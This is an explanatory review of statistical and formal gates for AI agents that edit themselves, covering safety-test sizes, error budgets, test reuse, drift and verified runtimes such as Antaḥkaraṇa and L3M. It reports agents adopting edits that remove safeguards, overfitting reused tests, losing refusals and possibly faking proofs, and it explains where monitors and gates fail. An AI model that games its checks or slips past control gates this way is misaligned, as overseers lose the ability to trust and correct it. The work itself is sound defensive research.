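With 16 tasks, PACE avoids the greedy gate's loss of accuracy mainly by accepting almost nothing, since it requires at least eight more wins than losses. With 128 tasks, the rules hardly differ. Shawn found that greedy acceptance reduced accuracy, and Hu and Tang saw the same in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones. So although greedy acceptance adopts many useless edits, these do not always make the agent worse.

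Hu and Tang also derive the measured gain a gate should require if the operator knows what the proposals are usually like. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, s the spread of true effects, and e the typical measurement error. If errors are independent, the threshold is −μe²/s². For proposals that lose 2 points on average, with a spread of 4 and an error of 5, the threshold is 3.1 points. Four times as many tasks would halve the error and lower the threshold to 0.8 points. A 5% significance test on the smaller set would require about 8.2 points, regardless of what the proposals were like. In the replay with 16 tasks, a gate built on this idea gained 0.28 points per decision, more than the greedy, McNemar and PACE gates in the table but far less than the 1.40 points from always choosing the best rewrite. This gate needs a trial run with a large test set to estimate μ and s.

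### What a safety check has to show

SAGE and PACE test whether a candidate is better at its tasks. An edit can pass that test by removing a safeguard that slowed the agent down. The same test wouldn't work on harmful situations either, because the incumbent already resists all 20 impostors. No candidate could beat it on any task, so the gate would reject every edit, however safe.

The shop could reverse the test and reject a candidate only if it is significantly more harmful than the incumbent. Suppose a candidate gives the account away in 4 of the 20 impostor tasks and the incumbent does so in none. Four losses and no wins have a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is not significant at 5%, so the shop would adopt the candidate. With only four impostor tasks, no candidate could fail. Having too few tasks therefore makes the shop more likely to adopt a harmful candidate under this test,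 whereas in a test of usefulness it makes the shop more likely to keep the incumbent.

A safety gate should therefore assume that the candidate is too dangerous and accept it only when the results are strong evidence against that assumption. This requires a limit, such as a harm rate of 5%. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on the risk of changes to AI agents, defines two properties of such a gate. The gate is valid if its probability of approving an agent above the limit is at most a small value α. It is powerful if it is likely to approve an agent that is safely below the limit. A gate that rejects everything is valid but useless, so there must be enough test runs to make the gate both valid and powerful.

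*agent-risk* also proves that if too many runs end before anyone can tell whether harm would have followed, no procedure is both valid and powerful, however many runs there are. The shop should therefore let each impostor conversation run to its end, and count any it has to cut off as a harm.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent does harm in a share h of independent runs, the chance of n runs without harm is (1 − h)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 5%, the shop needs 59 runs without harm, because an agent with a harm rate of exactly 5% would have a 0.95^59, or 4.8%, chance of achieving that. For a limit of 1% it needs 299 such runs, and for 0.1% about 3,000. Passing all 20 impostor tasks shows only that the candidate's harm rate is below 14%.

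Doctors use the rule of three for this: if n cases pass without a complication, the upper bound on the complication rate is roughly 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the rule's use to medical papers of the 1990s, which warned against treating an unseen complication as impossible. When some harms do occur, the exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the harm rate at which a count that low would occur with a chosen small probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the interval because its lower end is often zero when harm is rare, but a gate depends on the upper end.

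Public safety benchmarks are too small to reliably detect the rarest harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 tries would produce none on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark 73.1% of the time. Finding no harmful output on 520 prompts bounds the rate below 0.57%, and the same result on the largest suite in that review, with 2,100 prompts, bounds it only below 0.14%.

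A strict test also rejects good edits. An edit with a true harm rate of 2%, well below a limit of 5%, gets through 59 runs without harm only 30% of the time. Running more tests and allowing a few harmful runs can reduce these rejections. The table shows how often edits with different true harm rates would pass.

| Pass condition | Limit shown with 95% confidence | True rate 5% | True rate 2% | True rate 0.2% |
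|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 harms in 20 runs | 14% | 36% | 67% | 96% |
| 0 harms in 59 runs | 5% | 5% | 30% | 89% |
| At most 4 harms in 181 runs | 5% | 5% | 70% | over 99% |
| 0 harms in 299 runs | 1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 55% |

If a gate allows no harmful runs, testing can stop at the first one because the edit has already failed. The postcode edit, which gave the account away in 70% of runs, would usually fail within one or two conversations. To pass, an edit must complete all 299 runs without harm.

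A bet like the one in PACE can give the same guarantee. The stake starts at 1, is multiplied by 1/0.95 after every clean run, and drops to 0 after a harm. This bet is fair if the harm rate is exactly 5%. The stake passes 20 after 59 clean runs. A more cautious bet, also fair at 5%, multiplies the stake by 1.03 after a clean run and by 0.43 after a harm. It needs 102 clean runs to pass 20, but a candidate with one harm can still pass after 130 clean runs. The shop can check the stake at any time and doesn't have to choose the number of runs beforehand.

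All these figures assume independent runs. Sixty runs made of 20 impostors played three times each are less informative than 60 different impostors, because an assistant that resists one impostor once will probably resist the same one again. In repeated runs of the same task, So and colleagues found that harm had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.46, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always identical). A standard correction divides the 60 runs by 1 + (3 − 1) × this correlation, which makes them equivalent to between 31 and 47 independent runs. The bound is then 6% to 9%, not 5%.

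Repeating a test still helps to find tasks on which an agent sometimes does harm. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the model Llama 3.1 8B on each harmful prompt 20 times, with different random seeds and settings. A single run disagreed with the majority result on about 7.5% of the prompts, and the paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. A safety gate should count every harm rather than take a majority vote, which would treat a prompt that produces harm in 3 of 20 runs as safe. If the shop has time for only 60 runs, testing 60 different impostors once each is better than testing 20 impostors three times each.

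### Choosing the rule

A gate can require the updated agent to cause no harm in the test suite, to do no worse than the current agent, or to keep its harm rate below a fixed limit.

| Rule | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm in a suite of given size | Common if the suite is small: a candidate that does harm in 5% of runs passes 20 tasks 36% of the time | Rare for very safe candidates, but one unreliable test can block every edit | As many runs as there are tasks | Checks with the same result every time, and a first screening |
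| No worse than the incumbent, within a margin | The candidate may share the incumbent's faults, and may be worse by up to the margin | Common if the margin is small | Both versions must run: about 270 times each for a margin of 3 points when both do harm in 2% of runs | Mild harms for which the operator has accepted the current rate |
| Harm rate below a fixed limit | At most 5% for a candidate at the limit | 70% for a candidate at 2% with 59 clean runs, and 30% with the 181-run rule | 59 runs for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% | Serious or irreversible harms |

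The rule against any harm in testing suits code that behaves the same way each time, such as the refund script, because one run shows whether it blocks a given request. When behaviour varies between runs, passing without harm amounts to meeting a fixed limit on the rate of harm that nobody chose and that depends on the size of the suite.

Operators can also forbid new harms, those that the candidate causes but the incumbent does not. SafeEvolve does this for successful attacks. According to a calculation by So and colleagues, a gate needs about 200 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a new harm that occurs in 0.8% of pairs. Comparing the two versions' overall harm rates takes about 700 runs of each to distinguish 0.8% from 2.5%.

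Statisticians call the rule with a margin a non-inferiority test. The margin has to be explicit, because if the shop only required the candidate's harm count to be no higher than the incumbent's, luck would decide many cases, as it does for a greedy gate. With a margin of 1 point and a harm rate of 1% in both versions, the test needs roughly 1,200 runs of each, so the comparison saves money only when the operator can tolerate a fairly large margin. It suits problems such as a slightly wrong tone or the refusal of harmless requests. It is poorly suited to account theft, because small increases in harm within the margin can add up over many edits.

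For serious harms I would rather trust a fixed limit, since it does not move when the incumbent gets worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends such limits to companies that rely on models they don't control. It advises them to write explicit rules for behaviour with measurable thresholds, and not to rely on the provider's benchmarks or on averages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests stricter gates for tools that can do a lot of damage and looser ones for assistants that only read data, because strict gates delay useful updates.

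The limit on the harm rate should depend on how often the dangerous situation arises. If 50 impostors a year try to take over an account at the shop, a harm rate of 1% means one stolen account every two years on average. But an impostor who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of success at that rate, so the shop should also cap the number of attempts, using ordinary code that the agent cannot edit.

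The shop should apply the limit separately to the group of tasks for each of its four safeguards. An assistant that is too dangerous in any one group then has at most a 5% chance of passing, so no correction for the number of groups is necessary. However, the chance of wrongly rejecting a candidate grows with the number of groups. A candidate with a harm rate of 0.2% in each group has an 89% chance of passing one test that requires 59 clean runs, but only about a 62% chance of passing all four.

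The shop should run the incumbent through the same test before it starts using the gate. If the incumbent's true harm rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without harm, and so does any equally safe candidate. The shop can then improve the incumbent or run a longer test that tolerates a few harms. If it raises the limit instead, a person should make that decision before seeing any candidate's results.

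## Deciding on hundreds of edits with the same tests

The shop now has a rule for judging one edit, but its proposer writes a new edit every night. Suppose the next 64 candidates are no better than the incumbent. A gate with a 5% threshold rejects each of them 95% of the time, but it rejects all 64 only 4% of the time, since 0.95^64 is about 0.04. The chance that at least one worthless edit is adopted is 96%, and on average three are. That chance passes one half after only 14 candidates.

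The safety test has the same weakness. A candidate that gives the account away in 5% of conversations completes 59 clean runs about one time in twenty. If the proposer keeps resubmitting that candidate after each rejection and every attempt uses new conversations, the candidate has an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

### A budget for mistakes

An error budget limits the chance of any wrong acceptance across a series of edits. The developer sets the limit, say 5%, and gives each decision a share of it as its threshold. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is never more than the sum of the shares. With 64 candidates and equal shares, each threshold is about 0.08%. In a betting test like the one in PACE, the stake must reach 1 divided by the threshold. That target is 1,280 at this threshold, compared with 20 at 5%, so a candidate needs 18 straight wins instead of 8.

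Equal shares work only if the shop knows in advance how many candidates it will test. Otherwise the shares have to shrink so that they never add up to more than the budget. One choice is to make them proportional to 1/k², where k is the number of the decision. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the k-th decision gets

0.05 / (1.645 × k²).

The tenth decision gets about 0.0003, which raises the target stake to 3,290. The stake reaches 2,217 after 19 straight wins and 3,325 after 20, so the tenth edit needs 20. The table shows the effect on both kinds of test, and its last column gives the chance that a candidate with a true harm rate of 0.2% passes the safety test.

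| Decision | Threshold | Straight wins needed to show an improvement | Clean runs needed to show a harm rate below 5% | Chance that a safe candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without a budget | 5% | 8 | 59 | 89% |
| 1st | 3.0% | 9 | 69 | 87% |
| 10th | 0.03% | 20 | 158 | 73% |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 32 | 248 | 61% |

The budget is a much bigger obstacle for the usefulness test than for the safety test. Few edits fix 20 tasks out of 100 without breaking any, but the shop can produce 158 impostor conversations by running its simulation longer.

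Shawn chose not to correct for the number of candidates tested over a whole run. PACE accepts each worthless candidate with a probability of at most 5%, so 100 of them lead to at most five useless edits on average, far fewer than with a greedy gate. Shawn also tried limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of acceptances that are wrong, but that rule was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. Wu and colleagues argue for the stricter approach of limiting the chance of even one wrong acceptance, because accepted edits stay in place and a single harmful one can lower performance permanently.

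The two arguments fit different gates. A useless line in the prompt does the shop little harm, and a later edit can remove it, but an assistant that gives accounts away does damage from its first day. So the shop can reasonably run its usefulness test at 5% per decision and keep the error budget for the safety test.

### Spending the budget only on serious candidates

In the table, the shares shrink with every candidate, including those that had no chance of being adopted. Wu and colleagues avoid this in SGM, their statistical version of the Gödel machine, by testing in two stages. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark, each change first goes through a screening of four to six pairs of short training runs. Promising changes go on to confirmation, with 12 to 30 pairs of longer runs that use new random seeds. Only confirmations use the budget, because screening alone can never adopt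 a change.

The k-th confirmation gets the share δ/(k × H), where δ is the total budget and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B for a run of B rounds. With a budget of 10% and six rounds, H is 2.45, and the first three confirmations get 4.1%, 2.0% and 1.4%.

Wu and colleagues tested this by adding four points to the accuracy of every candidate that reached confirmation. Their rule accepted a candidate at its first confirmation, in round 1, and used 7.5 of the 10 percentage points over three confirmations. A rule that set the shares by round number had its first confirmation in round 3, when the share was down to 1.4%, and accepted none of the four candidates that reached confirmation. Confirmations happened in different rounds in the two runs, so luck may account for part of the difference.

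With real changes to the training settings, SGM accepted a change in one of ten rounds on CIFAR-100. That change raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 pairs of runs. The gate also rejected all eight changes to an agent that had nearly mastered a simple balancing game, all of which had made the agent worse on average. In a test on a mathematical optimization problem, it accepted improvements of less than 3%, but with budgets of 30% to 35%, which would be far too lax for safety.

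All the proposals in these experiments were simple preset or random changes. The paper also describes a betting version, but its stake carries over from one candidate to the next. After a good edit has pushed the stake well past the target, a slightly harmful candidate could pass. The stake should restart at 1 for each candidate, as it does in PACE. This flaw did not affect the CIFAR-100 decisions, which used lower bounds on the gain instead of the stake.

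The shop can use the same idea by running its usefulness test first and using the safety budget only for candidates that pass. If one candidate in ten passes, the hundredth candidate is the tenth to need a safety decision, and it needs 158 clean runs instead of 248.

### A budget without an end date

SGM's formula needs the number of rounds in advance, and an agent in service has no last round. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, replaces it with shares of

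δ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)),

which add up to exactly δ however long the agent runs. The constant matters, because the same formula with 2 in place of 3.39 would spend 1.69 times the budget. These shares shrink more slowly than the 1/k² shares, so with a 5% budget the hundredth decision gets about 0.0007% instead of 0.0003%.

Sengupta's gate also corrects for the effect that an edit has on the agent's own future work. If the shop's assistant sends customers without a working phone to an employee, for example, impostors may start trying something else, and the old comparison no longer describes the conversations the assistant has. The gate runs incumbent and candidate on the same tasks, computes a lower bound on the candidate's gain, and deducts a penalty. The candidate passes if

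lower bound − ε × W ≥ −t,

where t is a small tolerance, and W measures how far, on average, the scores have to move to turn the incumbent's set of scores into the candidate's. If the candidate scores 0.10 higher on every task, W is 0.10, and with ε at 0.2 the gate deducts 0.02.

The weak point is ε, the strength of an edit's effect on future conditions. Sengupta acknowledges that no method can estimate ε with a guarantee while the agent runs, so the operator has to choose it. W comes from test scores, so it doesn't account for tricks that impostors have not yet tried.

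Every decision produces a certificate that records the verdict, the share of the budget used and the measurements behind the verdict. An auditor can add up the shares to check that the gate stayed within its budget. If the evidence is too weak, the verdict is "no solution found" and the incumbent stays. Once the budget is used up, no further edit can pass. The gate can put a rejected harness back in the queue a limited number of times if that harness produced a good solution. Each retry is a new decision and should use a new share.

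Sengupta tested a larger system, of which the gate is one part, on 52 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The results provide little evidence about the gate, which was switched off for both models because one round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for the other scheduled components together. With GPT-5.5, the system solved 34 bugs, compared with 29 for a control that had the same scaffolding but none of the algorithms. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28, compared with 24 for the control.

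When Sengupta ran the gate alone with GPT-5.5, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent kept the control's configuration throughout. That run solved 36 bugs, seven more than the control and two more than the full system. Sengupta discounts the 36 because two runs of effectively the same agent can differ by more than the gain credited to the full system. Every figure comes from a single run. Sengupta adds that each statistical tool is sound separately, but nobody has proved that the combination keeps its guarantee when the agent produces its own edits and data.

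### What reuse does to the tests

An error budget counts decisions and assumes new evidence for each one, but the shop uses the same 100 ordinary tasks every night. The incumbent is in service partly because it happened to do well on those tasks, and the proposer has read the incumbent's failures on them. After enough rounds, the assistant can become better suited to these tasks than to its customers' needs, even if nobody tries to cheat.

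The theory goes back to two papers from 2015. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork and colleagues showed how analysts can consult the same held-out data many times if they learn only a little from each answer. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt applied a similar idea to machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard posts a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin.

Hu and Tang measured the effect of reusing tests in their study of Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. They fixed the main hypotheses before the first run. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the gate compared them with the current instruction on the same 16, 64 or 256 tasks. They measured true accuracy on a separate set of 600 tasks. With 16 tasks and a greedy gate, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the reused tasks than on the separate set.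 With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Scores on reused tests can rise even when an agent has made no real progress. On one task, sorting bank customers' questions, the score on 16 reused tasks rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the separate set fell by 0.6 points. With 16 validation tasks, the optimizer GEPA also reported a gain of 18.8 points on the bank questions, when the real gain was 1.2. On school mathematics, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse than the original.

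A better rule for single decisions did not improve results over whole runs. With 16 reused tasks, a gate calibrated on earlier runs finished an average of 2.1 points behind the greedy gate, though the difference could be due to chance. A gate that chose the best rewrite on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind. Using McNemar's test at the 5% level lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of accuracy on the two question-sorting experiments, which was most of the available gain.

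Hu and Tang suggest a possible reason, which they call lock-in. Suppose the shop's incumbent truly completes 75% of tasks but got lucky and scored 80 on the reused 100. A candidate that truly completes 78% will typically score about 78 and lose, unless the same tasks happen to favor it too. The incumbent's inflated score therefore makes a greedy gate stricter without any change to its rule. Adding a statistical test can then block most of the remaining good edits. Hu and Tang tried drawing new tasks every round in one setting, with three runs, and it did not improve the final result.

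These experiments measured average accuracy on text tasks. They show that strict acceptance rules are a poor way to get the most improvement out of a small test set, but they aren't evidence against using strict rules to guard against rare, serious harm.

The shop can estimate how much of a gain is real by using a small set of tasks that never influences a decision. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 such tasks. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget when it uses 16 tasks, and removed the average bias. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points. If the shop used this set to accept or reject individual edits, it would become another reused test.

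For safety, the shop can divide its impostors into two groups. A fixed group repeats every trick that has worked before, so that no edit can bring back an old failure. The other group is new for each safety decision, and only its results count towards the 59 or 158 clean runs.

### Losing a point at a time

Even a gate that measured every harm rate perfectly could let the agent become much more dangerous. Suppose the shop accepts any candidate whose harm rate is at most one percentage point above the incumbent's. The first assistant gives the account away in 1% of impostor conversations, and each edit raises that rate by one point. After 20 edits the rate is 21%, even though every decision followed the rule. The self-trained coding models of Shao and colleagues also lost their refusals gradually.

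Several of the gates above allow this. With the Infinity Machine's tolerances for score and cost, ten accepted edits could lower the score by 0.30 and make the agent 58 times as expensive. Performance can also fall under a greedy gate that uses fresh tasks. Hu and Tang derive the loss when every proposal is equally bad. If each is truly one point worse than the incumbent, and noise leads the gate to accept one in 40% of rounds, performance falls by an average of 0.4 points a round. After 100 rounds, the average loss is 40 points, and the log lists about 40 accepted edits, each with a measured gain.

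To prevent this, the gate should compare every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the incumbent. If the margin is three points above the reference, the total loss cannot exceed three points, however many edits the shop adopts. In the example, the gate would stop the fourth edit. The reference should be a version that a person has reviewed, and only a person should replace it, because a reference that updated automatically with each adopted edit would be the same as the incumbent.

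A fixed limit on the harm rate also prevents endless drift, but it gives no warning of increases below the limit, such as a rise from 0.1% to 4% under a limit of 5%. Comparing the assistant with the reference would reveal that rise, provided there are enough runs. The shop can reuse the reference's stored results as long as the model, the tools and the test tasks stay the same. If any of these changes, the reference has to run again beside the candidate.

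### Limiting what the agent can become

Another way to make many decisions with one test set is to limit the versions the agent can ever reach. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, who later wrote the argument about teachability, prove a guarantee of this kind for a learning program that changes itself. Their rule has two gates:

1. The error on a validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the real improvement the operator requires.
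2. The new model must belong to a family whose capacity is at most K.

Capacity here means the largest number of examples that the models in the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. A family with a capacity of 1,000 can memorize 1,000 suitable examples, including wrong labels, so a perfect score on them isn't evidence of learning. The capacity limit also lets us calculate ε, the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any model in the family. ε is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples.

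The first gate requires 2ε because both measurements can be wrong. The old model's true error may be ε lower than measured, and the new model's may be ε higher. If the measured error falls by 2ε + τ, the true error has still fallen by at least τ.

The probability that every accepted edit is a real improvement then does not depend on the number of edits, because ε covers every model in the family at once. The final model is also close to the best in the family. Wang and colleagues allow unlimited reuse of the validation set, as long as the operator fixes the family, the capacity limit and the thresholds before seeing it. An operator who adjusts any of these to the validation results needs new data. Wang and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if the agent can reach models of ever greater capacity, no amount of data guarantees that it will learn reliably. In their simulations, the two-gate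 rule accepted a few early edits and stopped, while agents without the capacity limit kept growing and did worse on new data.

The same reasoning gives a safety rule for an agent that can choose only from a fixed list. Suppose a person at the shop writes ten optional lines for the prompt, and the assistant may switch each one on or off, which makes 1,024 possible versions. A version with a harm rate of 5% or more has at most a 0.95^194 chance of completing 194 impostor conversations without harm. Multiplied by 1,024, this is still below 5%. The shop can therefore use the same 194 impostors for every edit, with one attempt per version, and the total chance of ever adopting a version that dangerous stays below 5%, even if the proposer has seen the conversations.

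An agent that writes its own text needs a much longer test. If it adds a single line of 20 words, each of which can be any word from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible versions, and by the same calculation the test needs about 4,300 clean runs. A fully rewritten prompt or new weights would require an impractical number of runs. In every case, the impostors also have to be a fair sample of those the assistant will meet.

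Wang and colleagues' guarantee applies to average error, so an edit can pass both gates and still add a rare harm that doesn't show up in the average. Developers who want the guarantee to cover harm have to measure harm in the validation set. The theory also considers one kind of self-modification at a time, whereas an agent may change its prompt and tools together.

### Looking after the accumulated edits

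The decision rules so far judge edits as they arrive, but edits already in service also need checking. The most detailed records of what can go wrong with them come from the self-healing harness of Tayebati and colleagues. Each rule the agent proposes starts as a candidate, which is already in force while the gate evaluates it. If it passes, it becomes active in later sessions, and the system records the case, the measurement and the gain that justified it. If it fails, it is retired. In 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which 1,244 became active and 1,062 were retired.

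Using candidate rules before they have passed is reasonable when the rules concern efficiency in a benchmark. Doing the same with the shop's postcode rule would expose real customers to it during the evaluation, so a safety gate should run the evaluation in a sandbox.

The gate replayed earlier sessions with the new rule where it could. For one benchmark of command-line tasks, replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment for each rule, so the gate only checked whether the original failure became rarer in the next three sessions. Without earlier history, it assumed that the failure had occurred every time before. The four runs on that benchmark retired no rules. On some customer-service tasks, the gate measured replay length in turns while the benchmark counted messages, so many replays stopped before reaching the behaviour in question. A safety suite should not count a replay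 that ends early as evidence.

The system also replays its collection of saved sessions with all active rules in force and reports a failure if any score has fallen by 0.05 or more, even if others have improved. This did not prevent a slow decline in one configuration, AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent began 0.017 ahead of an agent that never changed its rules, and in the last quarter of the tasks it was 0.016 behind. Over the same period, its active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the text the model read per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the unchanged agent. Every rule that became active had passed the gate. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the number of rules grew from 10 to 47, and the agent stayed ahead in every quarter.

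Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the extra rules competed for the model's attention or contradicted each other, but their data cannot separate the two. They give three reasons why the joint test missed the decline:

- It replayed only sessions that had gone wrong at some point, while the loss was spread over all the tasks.
- The loss was smaller than the 0.05 that the test looks for in a single session.
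- Replaying an old session may not reproduce the way the agent searches through a larger set of rules in real work.

The comparison with the unchanged agent did reveal it. That agent served as a fixed reference and worked through the same tasks as the changing one. The shop could make the same comparison every month by running the full assistant and the reference on a few hundred new conversations. It could also limit the number of active rules, so that a new one has to replace an old one.

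The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the gate from that of the rules, because Tayebati and colleagues did not run an agent that adopted all its rules without a gate. The self-healing agent had a higher average task score than the unchanged agent in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The system also cost 1.72 times as much to run and took up to seven times as long.

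Evidence about an edit can go out of date even if the edit doesn't change. Luo and colleagues list tasks, tools, programming interfaces and test sets among the things that change around a digital agent. A provider can also replace the model behind the assistant. Luo and colleagues recommend version records for robot safeguards, and these would therefore suit the shop's test results too. After a change of model, the whole suite has to run again, including on the reference. Sengupta's gate handles a related problem by checking whether the incumbent's scores trend over time. If they do, it widens the margin of error, so a candidate needs stronger evidence to pass.

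Removing an edit should require passing the same suite, because other rules may depend on that edit. In an emergency, when the shop needs a faster option, it should restore a complete saved version, including the memory, skills and prompt, whose test results are still current. Shang and colleagues recovered little performance when they removed only the faulty edits.

Rolling back a faulty edit does not restore the share of the error budget used by the decision to adopt it. If the proposer submits a variant, that is a new decision with a smaller share. Rolling back also does not undo what the faulty version did to customers' accounts, so the shop has to search the records for every contact detail that version changed and ask the account owners whether they made the request.

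## Proving a property instead of sampling behaviour

However many clean runs the shop collects, they are only a sample of the conversations its assistant could have. A proof can cover all of them if the property follows from the program's code. Suppose the shop's database changes an email address only when the request carries a token, a one-time electronic permit, and the code issues a token only after the customer has typed in the number sent to the phone on file. A programmer can read those few dozen lines and show that no email address ever changes without a phone code, for any customer, prompt or future version of the model. A caller with the right name and postcode might still persuade the assistant to attempt the change, but the assistant could not produce a token.

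### What a proof covers, and its price

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds guarantees of this kind into agents that a language model writes and improves. Each call to a model has a contract, a condition that its output must meet. Ordinary code rejects any output that breaks the contract, and a fallback with its own proof supplies an answer when the model fails to produce a valid one. A verifier, a program that checks proofs, then confirms that the whole agent meets the user's specification. The proof makes no assumption about the model's weights, so it still holds after retraining, unlike the results of a behavioural suite. On a benchmark of airline customer service, an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model completed 52.6% of the tasks without breaking any rules.

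The user supplies the checkers, and the proof assumes they are correct. If the shop's checker accepted a name and postcode as identification, the verified agent would give a customer's account to anyone who knew those details and still meet its specification. Meeting the specification also does not make an agent useful. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs that met it scored very poorly on the task.

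Writing an exact specification is hard even for software that people understand well. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents that proved properties of a small operating system. The agents first chose conditions that were strong enough to show that the system's core was safe, but too weak to connect the data on disk with files and directories. They never finished some larger changes to the specifications and proofs. Their failed proofs were still useful because they showed exactly which cases the specification had not handled.

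Many projects settle for model checking, in which a program works through every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. This finds every violation in the model, but the model has to be small, and a fault that needs more agents or steps than it contains will go undetected. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) therefore treats model checking and proof as separate achievements. Its AI agents wrote full proofs for database logging protocols that engineers had model checked heavily but never proved correct.

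### Antaḥkaraṇa: no action without a token

Deepak Soni used model checking on his agent runtime, Antaḥkaraṇa, which he describes in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*. The runtime separates drafting an action from carrying it out. A model drafts the action, and a component called the control ring issues one of four verdicts, from "allow" to a hard block, based on the action's type and a risk score. Only an "allow" produces a token, which works once and only for that action. The components that act on the outside world, called effectors, reject any request without a token.

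Soni wrote a small model of this machinery, with clock ticks, verdicts, tokens, an effector and a supervisor that can pause or stop an agent. The checker begins at the starting state, follows every possible next step, and does the same from each new state until it finds no more. It reached 291 states, and three rules held in all of them:

- No action happens without a matching, unexpired token that an "allow" verdict produced in the same tick.
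- Once the supervisor pauses or stops an agent, the agent does nothing in any later tick.
- No token works twice.

Soni's summary table credits the 291 states to all six of the runtime's core rules, but his detailed account covers only these three.

A faulty checker might approve everything, so Soni also wrote a broken version of the model for each rule, like the planted faults in an ordinary suite. In the first, an action can skip the ring; in the second, a stopped agent can still act; and in the third, a token can work twice. The checker must reject all three and report the shortest sequence of steps that breaks each rule. These sequences were 4, 8 and 5 steps long. The test suite includes these rejections, so an edit that made the checker approve everything would fail the gate.

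All of this concerns the model, and the running code might behave differently. Soni's tests therefore replay records of runs through the model and fail if the model does not allow one of them. A million synthetic runs, made to be legal, passed, and a hand-made run that bypassed the ring failed. The million passes show that the model accepts legal runs, but not that the real code always behaves legally. Monitors also sample the live system for violations.

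The risk score is the biggest gap, because the formal model leaves out the learned component that produces it. If the ring gave the shop's postcode request a low score, it would issue a token, and the thief would get the account without breaking any of the three rules. In a test of the whole path, Soni attacked a 7-billion-parameter model with 432 planted instructions. None led to a real action, but like any test, this one only sampled the system's behaviour.

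The agent may propose changes to its own policy, but the proposal format can express only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, and not changes to the tests or the checker. A fixed procedure compares the old and new policies to decide whether a change is a tightening or a loosening, whatever the proposer claims. A tightening can take effect automatically after it passes the tests, while a loosening always needs a person's approval. In Soni's example, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies somebody from 0.80 to 0.59 after several near misses, and the change took effect without a person's approval. The pipeline also closes any proposal whose predicted effect on stored cases turns out to be wrong. If nobody reviews such a system, it can only grow more cautious, and the shop's assistant would send more and more customers to the staff.

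Soni then took the runtime through six more releases, which added features such as memory, parallel tool use and a loop that improves the agent's abilities. The suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the core rules held each time, unchanged. One release added three features and needed no new rule. But the checker always gives the same result for the same 291-state model, so if the model stayed the same, passing again added no evidence about the new code. The evidence that the growing code still followed the rules comes from the replayed runs and the monitors.

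Soni checked five rules for the improvement loop over all 72 possible inputs to the decision to accept an edit. One rule excludes the model's own confidence as evidence of a gain. In one run on real hardware, the loop raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. The experiment did not measure harm.

Soni wrote the runtime, the model, the rules, the broken versions and the tests himself, and he calls this self-grading the fundamental limitation of any safety claim. He planned a public challenge for outside attackers and a deployment lasting months, but neither had produced results when he wrote the paper. Anyone can rerun the published checker with one command, but this only confirms what it finds in Soni's own model. His work is a clear example of how to build such a gate but offers little evidence of how well the gate would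 withstand other people's attacks.

### Proofs about the code itself

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The proofs cover parts of the running code instead of a separate model. If an edit breaks a proved property, the program no longer builds, so the build works as a gate.

An agent in L3M can write itself a new tool, but the tool must declare which permissions it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages, and it runs only if the agent already has them. Under this rule, the skill in *Practice Makes Unsafe* that sent configuration files to a team server could reach only the servers on the agent's list. If the team server were on that list, the files would still be sent.

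Eisenach and colleagues proved that an accepted tool directly names only approved building blocks. They offer arguments and tests, but no proof, for the larger claim that a malicious tool can never exceed the agent's authority. They have not proved that malicious code cannot affect the computer while it loads, or that a whole session is safe. The agent can also take a permitted action for a bad reason.

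They wanted to prove that a sub-agent never has more authority than the agent at the top of the tree. This seemingly obvious property fails one level down because every child also gets access to its parent's own branches in the code repository, which the parent's written permissions do not list. The theorem they proved includes these branches, and it stops applying where a person grants new permissions.

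An agent that writes proofs may also try to fake them. The fixed program in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* rechecks each proof instead of relying on the agent's report of success. It rejects the placeholders that Lean allows for unfinished steps and any command that could replace the theorem with an easier one.

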